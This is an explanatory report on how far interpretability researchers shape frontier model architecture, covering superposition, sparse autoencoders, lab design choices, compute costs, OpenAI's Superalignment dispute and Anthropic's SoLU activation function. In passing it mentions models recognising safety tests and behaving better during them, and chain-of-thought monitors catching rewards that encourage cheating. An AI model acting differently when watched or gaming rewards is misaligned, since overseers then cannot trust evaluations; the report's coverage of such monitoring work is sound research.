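# Interpretability researchers' influence on the architecture of frontier AI models

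## Who designs a frontier model and what interpretability researchers do

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that the large AI companies mostly pursue, attempts to reverse-engineer a trained network into algorithms that a person can follow. The field exists because developers design a language model's training process instead of writing its abilities line by line. The abilities emerge from training, and in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms behind them, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the work to gardening, since a person can water a tomato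 seed and weed around it with no idea how the plant works.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a handful of companies build them. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, every one of those companies had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls interpretability one of its core research bets on safety. Yet these teams mostly work on models that colleagues designed for other purposes. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the job was to take "mysterious black boxes" and try to understand what happens inside. The obvious alternative would be to design models that are easier to understand.

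According to Sharkey and colleagues, much early interpretability research used small or medium-sized models that were interpretable by design, such as decision trees and linear models, whose structure a person can more or less read. As networks grew, researchers turned to explaining single decisions of models they could no longer read, and later to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for general mechanisms. Some researchers kept working on interpretable designs, but analysis after training has "long dominated", according to the 2026 survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*.

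### The stages of building a model

Developers settle a frontier model in stages, and an interpretability team could in principle act at any of them.

A model's architecture is the fixed structure of its network, meaning its layers, connections and activation functions. An interpretability team with influence over the architecture could ask for neurons with fewer connections, or for an activation function that makes a neuron less likely to serve several functions. The number of layers and neurons depends on how much computation the company will pay for, and the team could ask to spend part of that budget on making the model easier to interpret. Researchers could also shape the training data, for instance by labeling documents with the concepts they contain and training the network to use those concepts explicitly.

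In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in that text. Whoever writes the objective, the quantity that training minimises, can add a term that favours tidier internals. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards good attempts, and training makes similar behaviour more likely. Models at this stage often reason in text before they answer. A safety team can read this text, called the chain of thought, or examine the network's internal activity, and if it finds that a reward encourages cheating, it can have colleagues fix the reward. The data, objective, optimiser and sequence of training stages together make up the training recipe. By the time of release, the company can change little else besides its decision to release the model, but a team can still audit the finished model and argue for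 a delay or restrictions.

Job listings give some idea of who makes these choices, though companies write them to attract applicants and they contain little about who approves decisions. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training*, which seems to be an older listing judging by the models it mentions, describes a Training team that works on architecture, datasets and optimisation and produces "model artifacts used by the rest of the company". The new hire would design architectures for intelligence and efficiency, and none of the listed duties concerns making a model easier to understand. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* also assigns architecture, data processing and optimisers to the Pre-training team. One of its sample projects is comparing the computing efficiency of different designs, but another is a visualisation of model internals, so architecture and interpretability work are not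 completely separate there.

The interpretability teams' job listings describe different work. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* describes the job as reverse-engineering how trained models work, including models that Anthropic sells. But it also mentions, in one sentence, an "Interpretability Architectures project" that the team runs with the pretraining staff, so interpretability researchers there have some contact with design. It is unclear from the listing what the project has produced or whether any of it has reached a commercial model. The role as described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), which a job site reposted, is broader and includes engineering models to have more understandable representations.

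Interpretability researchers' opportunities to influence a model are easier to document later in its development. OpenAI staff who study chains of thought run monitors on the company's largest reinforcement learning runs, and colleagues use their findings to improve rewards and training environments, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*. Anthropic's interpretability researchers took part in the pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Google DeepMind team discusses in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In both cases, the researchers worked on a model whose architecture was already set.

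### Neurons, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

One reason to want a different architecture is that the usual one is hard to interpret. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part made of neurons, which processes each token separately. A neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and applies an activation function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation. A common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

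The activation function matters to interpretability. Without one, a developer could rotate all the axes of a layer and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the model's output, yet every neuron would represent something different. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how an activation function breaks that symmetry and sets individual neurons apart, which can encourage features of the input (a language, a topic, a grammatical role) to align with them.

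Individual neurons often do not correspond to single concepts. For example, if a neuron fires on both German text and passages about Harry Potter, someone who sees it fire cannot tell which is present. Such a neuron is polysemantic, whereas a monosemantic neuron would respond only to German. Elhage and colleagues observed that monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

Their explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, suppose a layer has a single number, *h*, in which to store two features, *a* and *b*. It can give them opposite signs, *h* = *a* − *b*, and read them back as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0, then *h* is 0.7 and the readings are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. If both are 0.7, then *h* is 0 and both features are lost. The method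 fails whenever the features occur together, but it is still worthwhile for rare features. If each occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, they occur together in only one out of ten thousand.

Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement of opposite pairs, among more elaborate ones, when they trained very small networks on artificial data. In one experiment, the network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were common, but stored more when they were rare, with some interference between them. The experiments show that superposition can happen, but the researchers wrote that it was very unclear how much of the small networks' behaviour carries over to a full-size language model.

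If superposition is the problem, researchers can train models that have less of it, untangle it afterwards, or do both. The main tool for untangling is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Its training penalises non-zero entries, so that only a few are active at a time and, ideally, each has one meaning. In the toy case above, it would turn *h* = 0.7 into the pair (0.7, 0) and *h* = −0.7 into (0, 0.7). In a real model, the entries might stand for "friendship", "screwdrivers" or "Paris", the examples in Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*. A sentence about buying a screwdriver in Paris should then activate the entries for "screwdrivers" and "Paris" and leave "friendship" at zero.

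The rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, and the Google DeepMind team saw no sign of that error going away. Sharkey and colleagues add the more basic objection that the method splits up a network's activations but doesn't explain the weights, which do the computing. Its advantage is that researchers can apply it to a finished model without asking anyone to train that model differently.

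### Two explanations and what each predicts

That convenience could have two explanations. The organisational explanation is that researchers study finished models because they have no say in how companies build them. Another team picks the architecture for capability and cost. If this is right, changes that would make models easier to understand with almost no downside should go unused, because interpretability researchers cannot order them and the team that can has other targets. Researchers who control the design, because they run the company or train their own models, should start designing architectures.

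The scientific explanation is that researchers judge, with some reason, that changing a model's design is less promising than reverse-engineering whatever training produces. Many attempts to make a network's activations readable by design have performed worse than ordinary models. They have also let superposition "sneak through", as Sharkey and colleagues put it, so the readable part accounts for only some of what the network computes. If this explanation is right, researchers would give up on design changes even in research models, which are not meant for sale and do not need to be efficient. Researchers outside the companies, who answer to no product team, would also choose reverse engineering.

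These tests are less precise than they look. Academics can download a model that a company has published, but they usually cannot afford to train a comparable one. They may therefore reverse-engineer existing models more because they lack money than because of any view about design. A cheap change may go unused because it is useless. Companies also disclose little about the architecture of their best models, so outsiders can't easily tell which changes have gone unused.

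The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Researchers who expect no say over architecture have less reason to run experiments on it, so they collect less evidence that design could work and sincerely report that it looks unpromising. In such a case, I don't know how to separate the two explanations by asking the researchers, which is one reason to look at what they did as well as what they said.

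### Where cost fits

Researchers often answer that a model designed to be easier to understand would need too much computation. This answer fits neither explanation completely. Suppose an ordinary model reaches some level of performance with an amount of computation *C*, and an easier-to-understand model needs *kC* to match it. The extra computation is (*k* − 1)*C*. The value of *k* for a given design is a technical fact, but whether to train the model at *k* = 1.1, 2, or 100 depends on what the company wants to do with its computers. If *k* were 100, even an interpretability researcher in charge of the company would probably refuse, so lack of authority would explain very little. A refusal at *k* = 1.1 would reveal a good deal about the company's priorities.

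Nobody knows *k* well, and the published evidence conflicts. OpenAI researchers trained small models in which most weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls such models "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and unlikely ever to be used directly for pretraining frontier models. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) finds that models with built-in transparency typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. By contrast, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a small penalty that stayed constant across three orders of magnitude of computation. This result covers only one design, and the claim that a frontier-grade version is feasible extrapolates from its scaling trend, but it does make it harder to assume that the penalty is inherently large.

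The theory is not decisive either. Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition altogether would greatly reduce performance, since a network without it needs many more neurons to represent the same features. But they pointed out that companies pay for operations, and a neuron uses operations only when the network runs it. A mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its sub-networks, can have many more neurons for a similar number of operations, so they expected such models to contain less superposition.

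They also argued that reducing superposition slightly should barely raise the loss (the model's error) in any model. Training should settle at the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, where the slope is zero. A small step away therefore raises the loss in proportion to the square of the step, so halving the step quarters the increase. This doesn't show that a small step would make a model more readable, though they thought it might make the model easier to untangle afterwards. This is about as close as the early literature comes to naming a change that barely hurts performance, the kind that the organisational explanation predicts will go unused.

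Statements about how much computation a technique needs tend to mix a factual claim with a judgment about priorities. The Google DeepMind team acknowledged some progress on inherently interpretable models but saw "no signs that the techniques will become cheap enough" for frontier models. This is partly an informed forecast about *k*, and it deserves weight as one. But the people who allocate a company's computation decide what counts as "enough".

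Interpretability researchers would also have reason to study finished models even if they chose the architecture themselves, because these are the models people use. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the argument he finds most convincing is that people are probably safer if they understand a thing that could be dangerous. His team also values current models because they show behaviour that earlier ones did not, such as recognising a safety test and behaving better during it. A small research model may not show such behaviour. Researchers would therefore study Claude or GPT whatever their authority and whatever they thought of design, so the large share of work on finished models is weak evidence for either explanation.

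## How laboratories choose architectures and allocate compute

Developers' published reasons for their designs are more direct evidence of who influences a model than the topics interpretability researchers study. Companies that let anyone download their models often also release a technical report explaining many of their design choices.

### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, and its largest version had 405 billion parameters. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta explained that it had chosen an ordinary transformer, in which every token passes through all the weights, over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability". In an unstable run, the loss can jump suddenly, and the developer may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model. After pretraining, Meta also used a fairly simple method that trains on preferences between answers, because it considered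 more complex reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale. According to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta found that the simpler method needed less compute and performed better than one of the more complex alternatives.

Another choice concerned the resources needed for inference, meaning running the finished model. As a model generates text, its attention layers use information from earlier tokens. To avoid repeating work, the model stores a key for each token, which it uses to find relevant tokens, and a value, which holds the information to retrieve. These keys and values make up the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text and takes up a lot of memory. Each layer of the largest Llama 3 model has 128 attention heads, which work in parallel. The heads share eight sets of keys and values, so the cache is a sixteenth of the size it would be if every head had its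 own set. Meta said it chose this design to speed up inference and shrink the cache.

The architecture otherwise changed little from Llama 2. Meta attributed most of the improvement to better, more varied data and a larger training run.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made a different choice later that year. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used a mixture of experts to make training cheaper, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters process any one token. To make inference cheaper, it compressed the keys and values for all attention heads into one short list of numbers per token, and it reported performance comparable to standard attention. DeepSeek had already tested both techniques in its previous model. Meta later adopted mixture-of-experts layers in Llama 4, according to the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning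 of large language models* (2025).

The way DeepSeek-V3 balances work across its experts is a useful precedent for interpretability. If a mixture of experts sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but DeepSeek noted that too large a penalty makes the model worse. It therefore gave each expert an adjustable bias, which it lowered after any training step in which the expert was overloaded and raised when the expert had too little work. It kept only a penalty with a very small weight against extreme imbalance within a single text.

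A loss term meant to make a model's internals tidier would also serve a purpose other than prediction. DeepSeek accepted such a term because balanced experts save money, but still worked to keep it small. An interpretability term would have the same disadvantage and wouldn't save money.

### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

By 2026, developers wanted models that could work with a million tokens of text at once. In standard attention, doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation. The main architectural changes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) address this problem. Some layers merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, and each new token attends only to the most relevant entries. Other layers merge every 128 tokens, and each new token attends to all the resulting entries. In the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a new token at the end of a million-token text attends to 1,024 of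 about 250,000 entries in the first type of layer and to about 7,800 entries in the second. In both types, it also attends to the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

DeepSeek also changed how layers pass information on. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four running totals and mixes them between layers. Without a constraint, this mixing often made training numerically unstable. DeepSeek required the matrix of mixing weights to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to one. This prevents the mixing from amplifying the totals as they pass through many layers.

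Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The announcement describes a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters and a mechanism called attention residuals, which lets a layer retrieve selected outputs of earlier layers instead of a uniform sum of them all. Sebastian Raschka observes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that most of the model's new components are more efficient versions of existing ones, and that attention residuals are the exception.

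| Decision | Alternative | Published cost or gain | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge keys and values in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The attention in DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache, at a million tokens | Cheaper long texts | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Constrain the mixing between layers | Unconstrained mixing | No separate figure | Stable training | *DeepSeek-V4* |
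| Cap certain values inside the activation function at 10 | No cap | No loss of performance | Fewer outliers, stable training | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Use 16 of 896 experts per token in Kimi K3 | The less sparse Kimi K2 | About 2.5 times the scaling efficiency, together with other changes | More capability from the same compute | Kimi |
| Add attention residuals | A uniform running total | About 4% more training cost and 2% more inference cost | Slightly better loss and benchmark results | Raschka |

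The stated reasons for these choices, and for those in the 2024 models, do not include making the model easier to understand. *DeepSeek-V4* comes closest when it says the architecture had become "relatively complex" because DeepSeek kept many components it had already tested. DeepSeek plans to reduce the design to its essentials, but its aim is elegance "without sacrificing performance", and a simpler architecture would not necessarily make the model's internal features easier to interpret. DeepSeek also used two methods for stabilising training because they worked, while acknowledging that it did not really understand why.

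Choices made for efficiency can still affect interpretability. Merging 128 tokens into one entry probably makes it harder to trace which earlier word the model relied on. But both companies use a mixture of experts to save computation, and this may also reduce superposition, as Elhage and colleagues expected.

Developers are also willing to change the activation function, the component that Anthropic's interpretability researchers redesigned in 2022. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a new one to improve what it calls activation control. DeepSeek proposed replacing the common SwiGLU function with one that needs no exponentials or divisions, so that chips spend less time waiting for it. DeepSeek also plans to explore new forms of sparsity to save computation and memory, whereas OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers use sparsity to make the model readable.

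### What the published reasons leave out

Technical reports describe the model that worked and rarely mention rejected proposals or secondary benefits of a design. If a report does not list interpretability among the reasons for a design, someone may still have raised it. DeepSeek's cost figures have a similar gap. DeepSeek put the full training of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes earlier research and trials of other architectures, so readers cannot tell how many designs DeepSeek tried or what it spent on them.

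OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind generally do not disclose their best models' parameter counts, most details of their architecture or the results of trials with alternatives. So the companies that publish the most about their designs are mostly not the ones whose interpretability research is best known. These more open companies are also somewhat behind. DeepSeek estimated that V4's reasoning trailed the best models by three to six months, and Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that is trying to catch up with less computing power may care more about efficiency than the leaders do.

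Both explanations for the field's focus on finished models are consistent with the published reasons. Interpretability researchers' concerns would be missing from those reasons if the researchers had no influence, or if they had influence but no design worth proposing.

### From small trials to a full-size run

Developers cannot train a frontier model several times to compare designs, so they train small models, look for a pattern and extrapolate. Meta chose the size of Llama 3 this way.

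A fixed compute budget can be used to train a small model on a lot of text or a larger one on less. To find the best balance, Meta trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, using budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. At each budget, it plotted the loss against the amount of training text and took the lowest point of the resulting U-shaped curve. It then fitted a formula in which the best number of training tokens grows with the budget raised to the power 0.53. Using this formula, Meta estimated that the best model for its planned budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times the largest trial, would have 402 billion parameters, and it trained one with 405 billion.

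Developers cannot tell directly from a model's loss how well it will answer questions, so Meta made a second forecast. Meta related the training budget to the probability that a model assigns to correct answers, and that probability to accuracy on a benchmark. The forecast only slightly underestimated the finished model's accuracy. Meta chose the mix of training data similarly, by comparing small models trained on different mixes and then testing a promising mix on a larger model.

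A change meant to make a model easier to interpret would be at a disadvantage in this procedure even if nobody objected to it, because the small trials would show any increase in loss but not the gain in interpretability. Its supporters would need a separate measure of interpretability and some evidence that an improvement in a small model would carry over to a much larger one. The developer would then have to decide, without help from the scaling curves, how much extra loss to accept for that improvement.

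Laboratories have some room for compromise, though. Meta found that its curves became flatter near the lowest point as compute budgets grew, so small changes in the balance between model size and training text barely affected performance. Elhage and colleagues similarly argue that a small reduction in superposition should barely raise the loss. But Meta's curves cover only the balance between size and text, so laboratories would still need to test how an interpretability change affects performance.

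A design that does well in small trials often has to work in a complete model of intermediate size as well. According to Raschka, Kimi K3 is essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot released a year earlier. K3 has about 58 times as many parameters. In V4, DeepSeek kept components it had already tested "to minimize risk". An interpretable design would probably need a similar intermediate model, and a research team may not have the chips or engineers to build one.

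Once a design has passed such a test, other companies can copy it. In K3.1 Pro, a later version of K3, Moonshot replaced 24 attention layers with a sparse type that DeepSeek had developed. Researchers with no authority over a frontier model might therefore influence it by publishing a design, but they would need to show a benefit that the model's developer values.

The design also has to suit the hardware. Meta spread Llama 3 across as many as 16,000 chips, with groups of chips handling successive layers. The first group also had to process the input and the last had to produce the output, so Meta removed one layer from each to balance the work. DeepSeek calculated how much data its chips had to exchange for each unit of computation, because chips sit idle while they wait for data. A design that adds few operations can still be expensive if it leaves chips idle, and estimates of interpretability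 cost based only on the number of operations would omit that expense.

### What a small penalty would cost

Suppose a change makes a model easier to understand, but the model performs only as well as the original design would with a fraction *f* of the compute. To match the original model, the company needs 1/*f* times as much compute, which is the multiplier *k* from the previous section. If the original training run cost $100 million, matching it would cost about $105.3 million when *f* is 0.95, $200 million when *f* is 0.5, and $10 billion when *f* is 0.01.

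The company could also keep its budget at $100 million and accept a slightly worse model. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen for illustration, an *f* of 0.95 raises the loss by about 0.26%. Whether users would notice depends on how that difference affects the tasks they care about.

Serving the model to users may also cost more. Under Meta's formula, a company that spends 5.3% more on training would train a model about 2.4% larger on about 2.8% more text. The larger model needs more computation per token. If serving the original would have cost $300 million over its lifetime, and the cost rises in proportion to model size, serving the larger model would cost about $7 million more, which exceeds the extra cost of training. The company could avoid this by keeping the model the same size and training it on more text, but it would then need somewhat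 more than 5.3% extra training compute. Some designs would also need more operations per token at any model size.

These calculations assume that *f* stays the same as models grow. If it falls with scale, a change with a low penalty in a small trial could have a very high one in a frontier model. A constant penalty across several sizes, such as the one *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reported, therefore matters more than a low penalty at one size.

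Moonshot accepted about 4% more training cost for attention residuals, so an increase of a few percent does not rule out a change. But it expected better performance in return, and an interpretability change might offer none. Moonshot also claims that K3 improved scaling efficiency 2.5-fold over K2. A 5% penalty would reduce that gain to about 2.4-fold and, if gains of this size take a year, set the company back by about three weeks. The 2.5-fold figure is Moonshot's own estimate and includes better data and training methods, but it suggests that a company could recover from a 5% penalty fairly quickly. At the same rate, a penalty that halved the value of its compute would set it back by about nine months.

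Companies already accept larger temporary overheads to protect a training run. One of DeepSeek's stabilising methods uses slightly older weights to decide which experts should process each token, and adds about 20% to training time while it is active. DeepSeek uses it only for a period after the loss jumps, so the overall overhead is negligible. The benefit is easy to see, because a failed run could waste months of work. A company that doubts it will ever need to read its model's internals has less reason to accept even a 5% overhead.

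### Who controls the compute

The companies' job listings do not show who can grant compute to test a competing design. The best-documented dispute over compute for safety research took place at OpenAI.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept the pledge, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total compute budget never came close to 20%.

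The pledge was also unclear. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI had never specified whether the team would get 20% of the compute each year for four years or 5% a year.

daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation, which put the team's share at 1–2% of compute. That figure alone does not show how far OpenAI fell short. If the pledge covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. For example, if total capacity grew fivefold, 5% of the original amount would be only 1% of the new total. The refused requests are stronger evidence that the leadership put other work first, although the people who described them were anonymous.

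OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. In a letter later in 2024, it described the pledge as a commitment of at least 20% of its secured computing resources to AI safety, and denied promising them to the Superalignment team specifically. On that reading, the team's budget alone would not show whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because safety work elsewhere in the company would also count.

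By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, after Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported in August that several other researchers had since left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

The dispute shows how little control a safety team could have over compute, even with the chief scientist as one of its leaders and a public pledge to cite. An interpretability team at OpenAI would have needed the same leadership's approval for the chips to test a new architecture in an intermediate-sized model. The dispute was about compute for safety research in general, so it does not show that OpenAI rejected a more interpretable architecture. It is also weak evidence about Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because it concerns one company in 2023 and 2024.

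## Anthropic's activation function designed for interpretability (2022)

About a year before OpenAI's compute pledge, interpretability researchers at Anthropic had enough computing power to train large transformers with a component they had redesigned. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with SoLU, which they designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Their largest SoLU model had about 50 billion parameters.

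The researchers tried this because polysemantic neurons had kept them from extending their earlier work to ordinary models. They had reverse-engineered one- and two-layer transformers that contained attention but no neurons. Despite a lot of effort, they had made very little progress on the first layer of neurons in any model. They guessed that preventing superposition during training would be easier than untangling it afterwards.

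### How SoLU works

Many transformers at the time used an activation function called GeLU. It multiplies a neuron's weighted sum, *x*, by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on *x*, so a neuron with a sum of 2 outputs about 1.9 whatever the other neurons do. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, makes that multiplier depend on the whole layer:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of sums for all the neurons in the layer. The softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each sum and divides each result by the total of all the results, which gives every neuron a share. The shares add up to 1, and each neuron multiplies its sum by its share.

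Suppose four neurons have sums of (4, 1, 4, 1). Raising *e* to these powers gives about 54.6 for each 4 and 2.7 for each 1, for a total of 114.6. Each 4 gets a share of about 0.476 and each 1 a share of about 0.024. Multiplying each sum by its share gives outputs of about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), which Elhage and colleagues round to (2, 0, 2, 0). The two strong neurons keep almost half their value, while the weak ones fall close to zero. If the sums are (1, 1, 1, 1), every neuron gets a share of one quarter and outputs 0.25.

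A feature that has a neuron to itself loses little strength. Sums of (4, 0, 0, 0), for example, give a first output of about 3.8. If the network instead spread a feature of the same overall strength evenly over the four neurons, as (2, 2, 2, 2), each would output only 0.5, and the feature would shrink to a quarter of its strength. Spreading it evenly over a thousand neurons would shrink it to a thousandth. Training should therefore favour giving important features their own neurons.

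### Performance and the extra LayerNorm

On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The loss was greater in larger models, which is a bad sign for a technique meant for frontier models. Elhage and colleagues expected some loss if the superposition hypothesis was true.

Anthropic's researchers fixed the problem by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm is a common operation that subtracts the average from each number in a list and divides the results by the list's standard deviation. The researchers thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later concluded that at least part of the improvement probably came from allowing superposition again.

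LayerNorm has this effect because its output doesn't depend on the overall size of its input. It turns both (3, 1, 3, 1) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.03, 0.01) into (1, −1, 1, −1). So when SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can enlarge it again and later layers can still use it, which Elhage and colleagues called smuggling.

The softmax in SoLU divides every neuron's value by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels any common factor, so LayerNorm applied to SoLU(*x*) gives the same result as LayerNorm applied to *x* × exp(*x*). The division that makes neurons compete therefore changes only the activations that researchers read, which they take from before the LayerNorm, and not the model's output. The exponential does affect the output, and it still gives an advantage to a strong signal in a single neuron. Before the LayerNorm, an input of 4 produces a value about 80 times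 as large as an input of 1 does, compared with about 5 times under GeLU.

Adding the LayerNorm removed the performance penalty. The researchers trained pairs of models, identical except for SoLU and its LayerNorm, at sizes from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the largest performed like one 1.01 times its size. The researchers thought these differences were probably noise. Scores on seven sets of test questions were also similar overall, although SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The SoLU models were less than 1% slower to train, and the comparison may have understated their performance because the researchers had not tuned their training settings.

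Elhage and colleagues also had to adapt SoLU to Anthropic's training system. For larger models, the system splits each layer's neurons across several chips, so a softmax over the whole layer would require the chips to exchange data. The researchers instead had each chip compute the softmax and LayerNorm over its own neurons. If one chip held the first two neurons in the (4, 1, 4, 1) example and another held the rest, each would output about (3.8, 0.05), and the two strong neurons would no longer weaken each other. In informal experiments, computing the functions separately on each chip made little difference to performance or interpretability.

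### The blinded test of 660 neurons

Some of the authors then judged neurons by hand. For each neuron, an evaluator typically spent a minute or two looking for a common theme in 20 passages containing tokens that activated it strongly. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The evaluators did not know which model a neuron came from. They judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, plus 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660.

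In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer model, which had 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, that is a difference of about five neurons and could easily be chance. The 25-percentage-point gap in the smaller models is less likely to be chance, because it appeared at several sizes.

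Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank. They suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a person can't identify in two minutes. In that case, the SoLU neurons might still be interpretable with more effort. It was also possible that SoLU works less well in very deep models. Either way, the result was discouraging for anyone who wanted to use SoLU in an even larger model.

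The 16-layer model with only the LayerNorm scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so the LayerNorm may account for some of the improvement. Elhage and colleagues wrote that adding the LayerNorm to restore performance preserved the gains in interpretability, but they published no blinded test of SoLU without it, which would show how much interpretability, if any, was lost.

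SoLU helped Anthropic's researchers with their interpretability work. They could now easily understand many neurons in early layers, including separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer seemed to respond to numbers only when they counted people. In a one-layer model, the researchers found a neuron for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits, and checked their interpretation against the weights. As expected, the neuron made random-looking strings of mixed-case letters more likely to come next. They described most of these interpretations as exploratory and had not systematically compared them with ordinary models.

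### Features hidden in small activations

The test's evaluators saw only text that activated a neuron strongly, but the smuggled features should appear in weak activations. A neuron could therefore pass the test while carrying many unrelated features, which is a more serious problem than the sample size.

Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. He sorted them informally and knew which examples were which, so his expectations may have influenced the result. The team nevertheless thought the effect was too striking to be false.

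Anthropic's researchers concluded that a SoLU model probably has two kinds of features. Some line up with neurons and are easier to find than in an ordinary model. Others are spread across many neurons and may be harder to find, so researchers who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss them and wrongly believe they understood everything. This would be a bad trade for a safety audit if the dangerous features were among the hidden ones. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement because they understood more features with it than without it.

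The Anthropic researchers had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general. In a note later added to the paper, they wrote that further experiments had made them doubt this, especially for designs that encourage clean strong activations, as SoLU does. They now thought their measure was probably a poor guide for designing models with monosemantic neurons. Neel Nanda, who had worked on SoLU at Anthropic, also called the measure "somewhat limited" in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open research problems. He invited other researchers to find a better one and to test whether smuggling really happens.

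Independent evidence supports the claim that SoLU changes a model's internals. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports an experiment that joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another through a trainable linear layer. Performance dropped more when SoLU layers fed into GeLU layers than when GeLU layers fed into SoLU layers, even though the two types of model scored almost the same on ordinary benchmarks. This suggests that models can perform alike while working differently inside, but it doesn't show that SoLU models are easier to understand.

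The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats smuggling as SoLU's main limitation. It suggests that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to use superposition, and that researchers may need to constrain the whole network.

### Who ran the project

SoLU is a useful test of the organisational explanation because the people behind it had unusual authority. Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, managed the project and drafted the paper together. Amodei and two others carried out the quantitative analysis of the neurons. The other authors included Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Nicholas Joseph and Jared Kaplan, who led the work on Anthropic's training infrastructure. Many authors contributed only to that infrastructure, so the author list does not show that all of them wanted SoLU in a commercial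 model. But the interpretability researchers clearly did not have to persuade a training team outside the project to give them chips.

The researchers also said they wanted to influence model design. They compared a neural network to a program and its architecture to the computer that runs it. In this analogy, they were reverse engineering the program, but as "the hardware designers" they could also choose a computer that made it easier to decipher. They hoped to discover such architectures and advocate for them, and called the search urgent because frontier models might soon take months or years to train.

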